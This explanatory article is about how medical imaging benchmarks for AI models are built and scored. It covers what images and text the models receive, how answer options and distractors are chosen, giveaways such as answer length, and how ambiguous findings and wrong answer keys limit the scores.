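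Smaller models did much worse, including some trained for medicine. The medical models Lingshu-32B and MedGemma-27B scored 43.2% and 31.8%. GPT-5 mini scored 39.7% and GPT-5 nano 30.8%. Phi-4 scored 22.2%, barely better than guessing. Reasoning at length before answering usually added five to seven points.

A November 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues tested some newer models, but on pathology slides instead of scans. On the teaching-library cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the exact diagnosis 60.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 39.9%. Pathologists had picked the views in advance, so these are key-image scores too.

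Yao and colleagues also varied the share of each case's images that the model received. The table gives accuracy for four of the models.

| Share of images shown | None | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.8% | 38.1% | 43.5% | 45.7% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Lingshu-32B | 32.1% | 36.3% | 40.7% | 42.5% | 41.9% | 43.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 24.0% | 31.8% | 35.7% | 37.1% | 41.4% | 40.7% |
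| Lingshu-I-8B | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 28.8% | 29.2% |

Most models improved fairly steadily with more images, so the images helped. Lingshu-I-8B scored the same with all the images as with none. Either it did not use them or something in the test set-up prevented it from using them, and its full-image score alone would not have revealed the problem.

### The expert-summary experiment

To find out where the models went wrong, Yao and colleagues took 200 random cases and supplemented the images with text. In one version, the text was the Eurorad author's summary of all the imaging findings. In others, the model first wrote its own description of each image, a summary, or both, and then answered using that text as well as the images. The accuracies below are calculated from the gains and ratios the paper reports.

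| Model | No added text | With the expert's summary | Gain from the expert's summary | Change with the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | about 35% | about 77% | +41.5 points | −3.5 to −12.5 points |
| GPT-5 nano | about 32% | about 82% | +50.5 points | −3.0 to −6.0 points |
| GPT-5 mini | about 44% | about 85% | +41.5 points | −6.5 to −12.0 points |
| GPT-5 | about 46% | about 88% | +42.0 points | −7.0 to −9.5 points |

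Expert captions for the individual images also helped, but the summary beat them by 8 to 15 points. The models' own text made every model worse, although the smallest drops were only six or seven cases out of 200. This is likely because a model that misreads a scan writes the mistake down and then treats it as fact.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is extracting evidence from the images and combining it. They think the reasoning that follows is largely adequate. Some separate support comes from two medical experts, who checked 202 steps in the models' explanations and found errors in 44. Of those errors, 34 involved misreading an image.

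The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because the author of a teaching case normally knows the diagnosis when writing the summary. In one test case, the correct answer is a laceration of the ureteropelvic junction, where the kidney drains into the ureter. The paper's outline of the expert summary mentions urine leaking from a breach at that junction and the stent that doctors inserted. A model could match "breach" to "laceration" with very little medical knowledge. The clinical histories were screened for leaked answers, but the summaries were not.

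In that case, seeing the tear is enough to make the diagnosis, so any accurate summary would give it away. The problem is subtler in cases like the 34-year-old's. An author who knows that the patient has sarcoidosis may write "symmetrical enlargement of the hilar nodes", the textbook phrase for that disease. If the same patient had turned out to have lymphoma, the author might have written "bulky nodes" and mentioned a slight asymmetry. Both descriptions could be true of the same scan, but each would hint at a diagnosis even with the name of the disease deleted.

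The summary may also contain information that is missing from the still images given to the model. Its author could use the complete scans, including everything that looked normal, while the model had only a few stills, so even a perfect reader of those stills might not be able to write the summary.

The scores give some reason to suspect that the expert summary does more than tell the models what an expert sees in the images. Two clinicians who answered 96 of the questions from the history and images got 77% right. With the summary, GPT-5 got about 88% right, and even the small GPT-5 nano got about 82%. It would be surprising for a small model to do at least as well as the clinicians if the summary only replaced its reading of the images with an expert's. This comparison is only suggestive, because the samples were different and the clinicians' was small.

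Given the experts' error review, poor image reading is probably still the largest single problem for these models, but the gain of 41 to 50 points likely overstates how much they would improve if they read images better. In a fairer test, a radiologist who does not know the diagnosis would describe only the supplied images, and the model would be given that description. Fifty cases might be enough, since an effect near 40 points would be obvious.

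### What the clinical information adds

Hospital reports come closer to this fairer test, because the radiologist usually writes them before anyone has examined the tissue. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o on the reports of 301 patients who later had surgery for a liver, lung or breast lesion. The researchers first gave the models the written findings with basic patient details, then added the patient's main complaint or history, and finally added the relevant laboratory results. They used the tissue diagnosis as the correct answer.

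The table shows the range across the three models and the accuracy a model would get by always naming the most frequent disease, calculated from the paper's patient counts.

| Organ | Always naming the most frequent disease | Written findings | Findings, history and laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver (101 patients) | 47.5% | 64.4–68.3% | 72.3–76.2% |
| Lung (92 patients) | 71.7% | 68.5–75.0% | 69.6–71.7% |
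| Breast (108 patients) | 63.0% | 64.8–67.6% | 63.9–65.7% |

None of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the liver group, though, all three models were right about seven or eight more patients. A real gain there is plausible, because some blood tests point to particular liver cancers. The group had about 100 patients, which is too few to detect a gain of that size reliably.

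It is hard to tell from the lung and breast results whether the extra information helps, because the models did little better than someone who gave the same answer to every question. GPT-4o, for example, did not correctly diagnose any of the 24 benign lung lesions. Its 73.9% accuracy from the findings alone came entirely from the cancers.

History seems to matter far less here than in the study of 129 public cases, where GPT-4o scored 75.5% from the history and answer options alone. Much of the difference may come from the vignettes, because quiz authors select the facts that make a case interesting, whereas the liver and lung patients' records supplied only a main complaint. Also, the hospital models already had the written findings, so the history had less to add.

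### Key images or the full scan

A radiologist in a hospital scrolls through the whole scan. RadM-Bench tested whether models could do the same, using 360 routine cases from the Chinese hospital. For each case, a radiologist picked the informative slices, a median of two images. The researchers also turned the complete CT or MRI series into video clips, with a median of 163 frames, and gave the models either every frame or about one in five.

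Even with the full scan, the radiologist helped by choosing the "window" that best showed each patient's disease. A window is the range of densities that a CT image spreads from black to white. One suited to lung tissue shows small lung nodules well but makes lymph nodes hard to tell from their surroundings. A builder who exported the 34-year-old's CT only in a lung window might hide the abnormality that the question is about.

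Each model listed five diagnoses, and two radiologists graded them from 0 to 3 for completeness, giving less credit for a correct diagnosis further down the list. The table shows the average scores of the four commercial models.

| Model | History alone | Key images added | One frame in five added | All frames added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
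| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Adding key images to the history raised the scores of all ten models in the study. Models usually scored lower with the full scan than with the key images, although the scan contained far more information. Eight models could process every frame, and all eight scored 5% to 31% lower that way than with the key images. When given one frame in five, eight of the ten models scored lower than with the key images. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking scored no higher with every frame than with the history alone.

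The paper's explanation is that the models could not pick out the slices that mattered. This is plausible, but the key images were still pictures, while the full scans were compressed video, which can blur fine detail. A follow-up could submit only the key slices, taken from the same video. If the models still did better with those than with the whole video, compression would not explain that difference.

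The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may search a scan better. A benchmark built on key images cannot measure any such improvement. Its score is best read as a model's accuracy after a radiologist has found the right slices, and it probably overstates the model's accuracy on the whole scan.

### Telling the model that the case is a quiz

The instructions a model sees can change its score even when the case stays the same. In *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input*, Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024) tested this on 150 consecutive quizzes from the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the history and the figure captions, without images. In half the runs, they also told the models that these were quizzes for specialist radiologists, meant to share knowledge of rare diseases, and that "common diseases are less likely to be asked".

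Claude's first diagnosis was right in 48.0% of cases with the extra sentences and 41.3% without them. GPT-4o's first diagnosis was right in 26.7% of cases with them and 22.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The right diagnosis was among GPT-4o's list of three in 36.0% of cases with the sentences and 30.0% without, a statistically significant difference.

Asari and colleagues attribute the gain to prior probability, meaning how likely each disease is before anyone looks at the findings. Prior probability also decides the earlier example, in which a radiograph fitted a common and a rare disease equally well. The mix of cases can even outweigh the findings. If the findings were three times as likely with the rare disease, the odds would still be 19 to 3 in favour of the common one in the clinic, but 12 to 1 in favour of the rare one in the benchmark.

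Claude's answers to one quiz fit this account. It diagnosed a lymphoma of the nose and sinuses without the extra sentences, but correctly named Rosai-Dorfman disease, a rare disorder of immune cells, when they were included. The hint could also make answers worse. For a patient who had lost vision around the time of an operation, both models listed the correct cause, poor blood supply to the optic nerve, among their diagnoses, but dropped it when told that the case was a quiz.

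The extra sentences announced a quiz but also included an explicit instruction to prefer rare diseases, so it is unclear how much effect the word "quiz" would have by itself. The hint is reasonable when the builder wants to compare a model with doctors who know they are taking a quiz. It would be a bad instruction in a clinic, where most patients have common diseases, so a score obtained with it is a poor estimate of how the model would do there.

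## Writing the answer options and removing giveaways

After deciding what to show the model, the builder chooses between an open question and multiple choice. Multiple choice is easy to mark because software only has to compare letters. But the options also help the model, which usually scores much higher with them than without them.

### What a list of options adds

Answer options raise a model's score partly by letting it guess correctly. If a model knows the answer to a share k of five-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/5. An expected score of 60% therefore corresponds to knowing half the answers.

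A model can also do better than blind guessing without recognising the disease. For the 34-year-old, it might rule out silicosis because the vignette mentions no dusty work, and lung cancer because it is rare at that age. Guessing among the remaining three options, it would be right a third of the time without using the radiograph.

The answer options also hint at what the image shows. If they are sarcoidosis, lymphoma, tuberculosis, lung cancer and silicosis, a reader who knows that all five can enlarge the lymph nodes in the chest can infer that the radiograph probably shows enlarged nodes. The list also lets a model select a disease it would never have produced without the options.

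The combined effect can be large. *Integrating Text and Image Analysis* (Busch, 2024) tested GPT-4V in November 2023 on 207 cases from the RSNA Case Collection, with 1,312 images. GPT-4V was right in 27% of cases when asked to name the disease from the history and images, and in 64% when given the archive's own multiple-choice questions about the same cases. GPT-4, which received the history but no images, was right in 18% of cases without answer options and 47% with them.

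Guessing explains perhaps half of GPT-4V's gain. If the questions had four options, a model that could answer 27% of them without options and guessed on the rest would score about 45%. The other 19 points could come from elimination and hints, but the two tasks are not directly comparable because the second used existing quiz questions instead of adding options to the first task's questions.

Newer models show similar gaps, though mostly on material other than case-based imaging questions. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 1,035 text-only diagnostic cases. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) used 1,365 knowledge questions about MRI physics and scanner operation, without patient cases. *CaseScope*, a pathology benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, is the closest to case-based imaging questions. It asked for the diagnosis of 436 teaching cases, both as an open question and with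 ten options.

| Study | Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busch | GPT-4V | 64% | 27% |
| Fang and colleagues | Average of seven models | 76.9% | 57.0% |
| Radau | GPT-5.4 | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.3% | 60.6% |

Luck matters much less with ten options and would add only about four points to Claude Sonnet 5.5's open score, but the actual gain was nearly 18. Some of that gain may come from strict marking of the open answers, since the automatic grading in CaseScope gave lower marks on average than blinded graders did. In the study by Fang and colleagues, the marking software was probably too lenient. Two physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the open answers it had accepted, so the true gap may be wider than 20 points.

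In CaseScope, 453 diseases appear only in the atlas cases and not in the teaching library. The commercial models scored 11.4 points lower on these than on diseases found in both sources when they had to name the disease, but 4.0 points higher when they chose from ten options. Apparently the models could recognise the right name for these diseases but often could not produce it, a weakness that a multiple-choice benchmark would have missed.

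Multiple choice is not always easier, however. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven consumer AI systems six scenarios in both formats, keeping each scenario's patient and images the same. The systems passed 8 of 42 multiple-choice attempts and 12 of 42 open ones. Several wrong options in the benchmark were answers the systems had given to open questions, so they matched mistakes the systems tended to make. The graders also failed systems that picked the right option for a bad reason, which removes most of the benefit of guessing. The result is fragile because there were only six scenarios, and a single neck case accounts for six of the ten attempts that passed only in the open format.

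Asking about the same cases in both open and multiple-choice formats is worthwhile. An open question is closer to the work of a radiologist, who isn't given five options to choose from, but someone has to judge whether a differently worded answer means the same disease. A multiple-choice score avoids that judgement but depends heavily on which wrong options the builder chose.

### Where the wrong options come from

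The wrong answer options usually come from the case's published differential diagnosis. An expert thought each disease on that list was worth considering for this particular patient, and that judgment is hard to reproduce otherwise. But many published differentials include only two or three alternatives, and some include none that would tempt a skilled image reader.

A language model can write the wrong options. Farajiamiri and colleagues used 104 questions for which GPT-4o and o3 drafted the three wrong options and a radiologist reviewed them. The review matters because a model can easily suggest a disease that also fits the patient. One of the 34 models tested was o3 itself, which may have had an advantage in rejecting wrong options it had written. It scored 85% across all 169 questions in the study, in line with other strong models, so any advantage was probably small.

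The third source is other diseases in the same collection. For CaseScope, Zhang and colleagues arranged diseases in a catalogue by organ, tissue of origin and behaviour, such as benign or malignant. For each case, software picked nine wrong options from the catalogue, starting with the disease's known look-alikes, then moving to more distant relatives. It could not pick a synonym of the correct answer, a broader or narrower term for it, or a disease that pathologists cannot tell apart from it on the standard stain. The last exclusion is unusual and useful. Applied to the 34-year-old's radiograph, it would remove lymphoma from the options.

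Models score lower when the wrong options are closer to the right one, so a builder can make a benchmark look easier or harder by changing only the options. In CaseScope, average accuracy among the 28 models with downloadable weights was 34% when no wrong option came from the same disease family as the answer, and 25% when five or more did. In questions that included a classic look-alike, the models chose one in 26.6% of their wrong answers, compared with the 14.7% expected if those answers had been spread evenly across the wrong options.

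The answer options have to include the correct diagnosis, whatever their source. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), the options for 18 of 70 case vignettes did not include the reference diagnosis, so no model could score above 74%. The researchers then added "none of the above" to every question, but most of the models never chose it in those 18 cases.

### Rules for writing a fair question

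The best-known convention for writing multiple-choice medical exam questions is to cover the options and try to answer. A knowledgeable reader should be able to name the disease, or come close, from the case alone. "Which diagnosis is most likely?" passes this test if the case contains enough evidence, but "Which of these statements about sarcoidosis is true?" fails because the reader can't answer it without seeing the statements.

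Two or three radiologists can easily run this test on a benchmark by answering the open version of each question before they see any options. If none of them thinks of the official answer, the question probably relies on the option list to narrow down the possible diagnoses. Their wrong answers are also good candidates for distractors.

Most of the other conventions are about the answer options. This bad version of the 34-year-old's question breaks several of them: "Does this patient have sarcoidosis with enlarged lymph nodes at both lung roots, lymphoma, Hodgkin lymphoma, asthma or a broken rib?"

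The first option stands out as the answer because it is much longer than the rest and repeats the imaging findings. A shrewd test-taker can discard Hodgkin lymphoma because it is a type of lymphoma, so if it were correct, "lymphoma" would be correct too. Asthma and a broken rib do not enlarge lymph nodes, so nobody who had looked at the radiograph would choose them, which in practice leaves two options. A better list would contain five diseases that could each explain the findings, written at the same level of detail and in similar wording.

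Experts' differentials often break the rule that options should be of the same kind, because the experts were not writing test questions. Yao and colleagues describe a MedThinkVQA case of disseminated hydatid disease, a tapeworm infection, with cysts in a young man's brain, lungs and liver. The wrong options each concerned a single organ: "Lung: pulmonary septic emboli", "Pulmonary metastases", "Brain: cystic brain tumour" and "Brain abscess". A reader who noticed only that the images came from several parts of the body could pick the right answer without interpreting any of them. GPT-5 still chose the brain abscess, so a giveaway does not help every model.

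### How MedThinkVQA was built

MedThinkVQA is a good worked example because Yao and colleagues report how many cases they removed at most steps.

| Step | Cases removed | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Collect cases from Eurorad | – | 8,067 |
| Keep cases whose expert listed at least five candidate diseases | 5,071 | 2,996 |
| Remove cases whose history names the diagnosis | 137 | 2,859 |
| Remove questions that four large text-only models all answered correctly | 1,074 | 1,785 |
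| Remove questions that four smaller text-only models all answered correctly after extra training | 180 | 1,605 |
| Remove questions to reduce the length giveaway and balance diseases and scan types | 706 | 899 |
| No count given | 179 | 720 |

The first step lets every option in the test set come from an expert. It also favours cases whose authors could think of at least four alternatives. These cases are probably more ambiguous than the average Eurorad case, or at least come from more thorough authors.

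In the second step, a language model searched each history for the name of the diagnosis, a synonym or an abbreviation. It counted hedged mentions such as "rule out X", but not symptoms that only suggest the disease, so a history that described painful red nodules on the shins would have passed.

The text-only runs were meant to catch such clues. On the 2,859 remaining questions, the four large models each scored between 56% and 61% without seeing an image. All four answered 1,074 questions correctly, compared with the roughly 330 expected if their correct answers had been unrelated. This suggests that many of the questions contained text clues that any capable model could use.

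Between these steps, the team removed options from lists that were too long but kept all the cases. They also edited each teaching discussion to drop mentions of the deleted diseases.

The published counts leave 899 cases, 179 more than the reported 720. An appendix confirms the figure of 2,859 but does not explain the difference. The paper mentions deleting duplicates and cases that might identify a patient but does not say how many, so these may account for some of it. The discrepancy matters little for the scores, but readers cannot fully reproduce the test set from the description.

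The other 7,347 cases became training data. Where a training case had too few options, GPT-5.2 wrote the missing ones, with instructions to match the existing options in length, structure and wording. The test questions have no such invented options.

### Why the right answer is often the longest

Before the team corrected for option length, the correct option was the longest of the five in more than half of the MedThinkVQA questions, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Someone with no medical knowledge who always picked the longest option would therefore have scored over 50%, not far below the 57.2% that the best model later achieved on the final questions.

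Case writers can unintentionally give away the correct answer because they know exactly what the patient had and write it out in full, but list the alternatives by their general names. In one test question, the correct answer is "Ureteropelvic junction laceration following blunt trauma", while the expert's alternatives included "Urinoma" and "Perinephric haematoma". The words "following blunt trauma" also match the history, which mentions an injury.

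Yao and colleagues found that models scored 5 to 10 points higher on questions whose correct option was the longest. If length caused that difference, it would have raised the overall score by roughly 3 to 5 points. Radau found a more severe form of this problem in the MRI questions, 84.9% of which had a correct option more than 1.3 times as long as the average wrong one. Among the harder questions, all five models scored 8 to 20 points higher on those with this imbalance.

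Neither result proves that the models were using length, because a diagnosis that takes many words to write may also be more distinctive and so easier to recognise. Rewriting the options to similar lengths and asking the same questions again would show whether the models were using length, and it would take little work.

Deleting questions, as the MedThinkVQA team did, loses cases that were hard to find, so it is often better to trim the correct answer. For example, "following blunt trauma" doesn't help distinguish the correct diagnosis from the alternatives, so the builder can cut it. When the detail is needed, the wrong options should be equally detailed.

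Counting characters will not find every giveaway of this kind. Another MedThinkVQA case shows a hibernoma, a benign tumour of brown fat. The correct option is "Hibernoma of the chest wall", and the wrong ones are three other tumours and a healing collection of blood. The correct option is not the longest of the five, but it is the only one that names the tumour's location.

The position of the correct answer can also give it away. In MedThinkVQA, the correct answer's average position is 2.84, while random placement among five options would average 3. With 720 questions, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. It is too small to help a model much, and shuffling the options for each run, as Radau did, removes it.

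Builders can search for such patterns by scoring simple rules, such as "pick the longest", "pick the first" or "pick the option that shares the most words with the history". Zhang and colleagues tested rules like these on a set of true-or-false statements about tissue, half of which were true. Treating the two shortest statements in each group as true was right 50% of the time, and treating the negative statements as true was right 51% of the time. If a rule clearly beats chance, the builder should fix the pattern it relies on.

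### Choosing distractors that fool a model

When an expert's list was too long for MedThinkVQA, Yao and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini on the question and, where possible, kept the wrong answers it chose. They filled the remaining places at random. This is a sensible way to avoid options that nobody would pick, but it has two drawbacks.

First, the questions become harder for o4-mini in particular. Suppose models A and B are equally good. Given an expert's full list of one right and eight wrong diseases, each answers 60% of cases correctly and picks one of the wrong diseases in the rest. The builder keeps A's wrong choice and a random three of the other seven wrong diseases. A still scores 60%. If B's wrong choice is a different disease, it is removed four times out of seven. If B then chooses the right answer in half of those cases, its score rises to about 71%, although it is no better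 than A.

Real models share many of their mistakes, which would shrink this gap. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the seven systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases in ClinEdge. But models from the same company probably share more mistakes than models from different companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 finished 2.3 points behind the leader on MedThinkVQA, and using an OpenAI model to pick the distractors could plausibly have made that much difference. Builders who use this method should pool the errors of several companies' models. CaseScope avoids the problem by choosing its distractors without a model.

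The second, more serious drawback is that a model may keep choosing a wrong option because that option is a reasonable diagnosis. If o4-mini answered "lymphoma" for the 34-year-old, the procedure would keep lymphoma and might drop silicosis, which is easier to rule out. The question would then be harder mainly because its answer was more debatable.

In one MedThinkVQA question, two wrong options (which o4-mini's choices may or may not have shaped) each named part of the official diagnosis. A 26-year-old woman had lost weight and had discomfort after eating. Her CT showed three separate compressions: an artery pressing on the bowel just beyond the stomach (superior mesenteric artery syndrome), a squeezed kidney vein (nutcracker syndrome) and a squeezed pelvic vein (May–Thurner syndrome). One option was "superior mesenteric artery syndrome", and another was "Nutcracker syndrome and May–Thurner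 syndrome". GPT-5 chose the first and was marked wrong because the official diagnosis combined all three.

The patient had the condition GPT-5 chose, and that condition accounts for her symptoms. None of the five options, as the paper lists them, names all three syndromes. Yao and colleagues treat GPT-5's choice as a failure to combine evidence from several images, and its explanation did leave out the other two compressions.

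The two clinicians who answered 96 of the test questions also audited those cases and marked only two as possibly inconsistent. This is only partly reassuring, because they could see the official answer and the author's discussion during the audit, and a second defensible diagnosis is easy to overlook once someone has explained the first. A stricter check would give a radiologist the question without its answer and ask what visible evidence rules out each option. If the radiologist cannot rule out a distractor, the builder should replace it or accept it as a second correct answer.

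## Fixing the correct answer when findings are ambiguous

A distractor that a radiologist can't rule out also casts doubt on the answer key. The repair depends on the source of the doubt, which can be the patient's record, evidence missing from the question, the experts' reading of the image, or the name of the disease.

### Where the doubt comes from

Some patients never get a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose a CT scan shows a small lung nodule, the radiologist calls it "probably benign", and the patient never returns. A benchmark that gives "benign nodule" as the answer treats one radiologist's guess as fact. Large collections of chest radiographs have a similar weakness. The labels in two of the best known, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, come from software that applies fixed rules to the text of radiologists' reports, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*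 (2025). Each label therefore records what one radiologist wrote, or how the software interpreted it.

The 34-year-old patient has a confirmed diagnosis of sarcoidosis, supported by a needle sample. The question omits that result and shows only a radiograph, which also fits lymphoma.

In other cases, experts disagree about what the image shows, including whether there is an abnormality at all. One radiologist may see a faint haze at the base of a lung as early pneumonia, while another may attribute it to the patient taking a shallow breath.

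Finally, a disease can have several correct names. A reader could call the 34-year-old's disease "sarcoidosis", "thoracic sarcoidosis" or "stage I sarcoidosis", the term for enlarged chest nodes with clear lungs. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* requires the most specific diagnosis, so the reader has to guess how much detail the answer key contains. Archives also name diseases inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues found one picture of a solitary fibrous tumour filed under four chapters and two names.

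Precise answers can be marked wrong when they can't be matched to a fixed list of diagnoses. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) used software to match each model's answers to a list of 370 skin conditions. The software matched every answer from two of the models but only 89.4% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to use more specific terms. Unmatched answers counted as wrong.

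A list of accepted names, written before the test, largely solves the naming problem, and more opinions can help to settle a disputed finding. But no number of opinions on the 34-year-old's radiograph will show whether the patient has lymphoma. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish between uncertainty that comes from the annotators and uncertainty inherent in the image. Extra annotators reduce only the first. The two are hard to separate in practice, since experts may disagree because the image is ambiguous or because their instructions were unclear.

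### How much experts disagree

A simple percentage can exaggerate agreement. If two radiologists each mark a random 10% of films as abnormal, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both call most films normal. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

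Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two radiologists agreed on 91% of films, and 82% agreement were expected by chance, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

Three of 17 radiologists checked each study for the RSNA chest radiograph benchmark. Wei and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested labels as "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". "Agree Mostly" was meant for plausible labels, including subtle or doubtful findings, but the radiologists used it inconsistently. The team therefore merged it with "Disagree" and lost a possible record of uncertain cases.

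Across the 1,000 candidate studies, overall kappa between the individual radiologists and the majority of the three was 0.622. Agreement should be higher in the 200 studies that became the benchmark, because at least two radiologists had fully accepted the labels of each one. Among individual findings, kappa was highest for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest), at 0.809. It was only 0.484 for airspace opacity (a whitening of the lung where fluid or other material has replaced air).

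These figures overstate agreement because each radiologist's own vote counted towards the majority. Three people tossing coins would each match their majority 75% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so their kappa would be 0.5 despite no real agreement. The kappa for airspace opacity is close to 0.5, although the exact comparison depends on how often the radiologists marked the finding. The overall kappa of 0.622 roughly corresponds to a kappa of about 0.25 between any two radiologists. The radiologists also started from the same suggested labels, which probably made their answers more similar.

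Experts disagree even about findings that seem simple. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, analysed 500 CheXpert radiographs that five radiologists had each read independently. All five agreed on whether the heart was enlarged in 162 of the radiographs, and they split three to two in another 142.

Experts also do worse on images that models misclassify. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, studied magnified photographs of skin lesions. They trained five types of image-recognition network and selected 190 images that all of them had misclassified, plus 80 that all had classified correctly. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed the lesions without seeing the dataset's labels. Agreement (kappa) between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the label was 0.61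 for the images the networks had classified correctly and 0.08 for those they had misclassified.

The hard images may not contain enough information for a diagnosis. Skin tumours are best diagnosed from tissue because different lesions can look alike, and 18 of the 270 images were blurred or otherwise poor. Wrong labels would have produced the same pattern, since a network that classified a mislabelled lesion correctly would have been marked wrong. But the dermatologists agreed less with one another on the hard images (a kappa of 0.275, against 0.456), which suggests that many were ambiguous, because if bad labels were the whole explanation, the experts should have agreed with one another and rejected the label.

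### The highest score a reader can expect

Ambiguity limits how well even a perfect reader can do. Imagine a reader who notices everything in the image and knows exactly how often each disease produces such a picture. In case i, the likeliest diagnosis has probability p_i given the evidence shown. If the reader names that diagnosis, the chance of being right is p_i, and no other answer has a better chance. Over n cases, then, the highest accuracy that any reader can expect is the average of these probabilities:

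highest expected accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

Suppose the likeliest diagnosis has a probability of 0.95 in 60 of 100 cases and 0.55 in the other 40. The highest expected score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55, or 79%. A perfect reader could score higher or lower by luck, but would score between 72% and 86% about 95% of the time. If a model scored 90%, it would be reasonable to suspect that it had used something other than the medical evidence, such as a giveaway in the options or a memory of the published case, though the probabilities could also be wrong.

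In the sarcoidosis example, suppose a benchmark contained 100 patients with the same cough and the same appearance on the radiograph, of whom 70 had sarcoidosis, 15 lymphoma, 10 tuberculosis, 3 lung cancer and 2 silicosis (invented numbers). The best strategy would be to answer "sarcoidosis" every time, which would score 70%. The 30 wrong answers would not be evidence of poor image reading. To get the 15 lymphoma cases right as well, a model would need information that the radiograph does not provide.

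The ceiling on accuracy is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probabilities. Experts' votes are a poor substitute. If ten radiologists each think sarcoidosis is 70% likely, all ten will name it, and the answer will look certain. Asking each radiologist for a percentage is better, but they would need to know whether to assume the mix of patients in a clinic or in the benchmark.

The calculation changes if the answer key is a majority opinion. Elangovan and colleagues predict that an expert's accuracy will equal the average share of the panel that voted for the majority answer. They tested this with three radiologists who were not on the CheXpert panel. For an enlarged heart, the average majority share was about 81%, and the radiologists' average accuracy was also 81%. Across all nine findings, their accuracy averaged 63% when the panel had split three to two and 95% when it was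 unanimous.

The table gives accuracy for two findings, an enlarged heart and medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Panel agreement | Enlarged heart: radiologists | Enlarged heart: Gemini 3 | Devices: radiologists | Devices: Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 66% | 63% | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 79% | 72% | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 98% | 91% | 98% | 72% |
| All 500 films | 81% | 75% | 93% | 72% |

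With devices, the radiologists led by 5 points on the most disputed films and by 26 on the unanimous ones. A benchmark full of disputed cases could therefore make a weak model look nearly as good as a radiologist. It could also hide differences between models. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 appeared better than the stronger Gemini 3 on the most disputed films.

Elangovan and colleagues go too far, however, when they extend the prediction to every classifier. The majority opinion is a fixed answer, so a model that had learned how the panel tends to judge could match it more often than a typical member does. The radiologists in their own study scored 90% on devices where four of five panel members agreed, although the formula predicts 80%. Average agreement is a good guide to how an ordinary expert will score against a panel, but it is not a strict limit. The strict limit applies when the correct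 answer is the patient's actual disease and the evidence shown is not enough to determine it.

### When the answer key is wrong

A correct reader loses marks when the answer key is wrong. Suppose the 34-year-old's doctors had skipped the needle sample and the author had published the case as lymphoma. A model that correctly answered "sarcoidosis" would then be marked wrong.

A few errors like this can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 6 of 100 questions. Model A diagnoses 96 patients correctly, including those six, and scores 90. Model B diagnoses 92 correctly but gives the same wrong answer as the key on all six, so it scores 98. This is an extreme case, but models and case authors can learn the same mistaken associations from the same literature.

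The largest re-checks by physicians have been of text questions. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), at least three US physicians reviewed each question in the test portion of MedQA, a popular set in the style of the US medical licensing examination. They answered the question themselves, judged the official answer and noted any missing information. About 3.8% of the questions lacked something necessary, such as a figure or a laboratory result, 2.9% probably had a wrong answer, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. Google's Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on the test, so it made only slightly more errors than there were faulty questions. The faulty questions don't necessarily explain most of those errors, because a model can still match the official answer to a faulty question.

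Other sets have worse problems. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), which asks about hospital records, one emergency physician audited 241 items covering about 120 questions. The physician rated 44% of the reference answers fully correct and 29.5% wrong, and found that most of the rest needed revision. Some of these judgements may be mistaken because there was only one reviewer, but even half that error rate would make the scores hard to interpret. In *Medmarks* (2026), physicians reviewed samples from four common question sets and found questions that referred to a missing photograph or heart tracing.

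For image questions, the evidence comes mostly from reviews of models' mistakes. In *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two senior clinicians and a medically trained annotator identified the main cause of each of 70 model errors. They attributed 29 to the question or its data, 21 to reasoning, 15 to reading the image, and the other five to scoring problems or shortcuts. The paper does not treat these counts as an estimate for the whole benchmark, but not every wrong answer shows a lack of medical skill.

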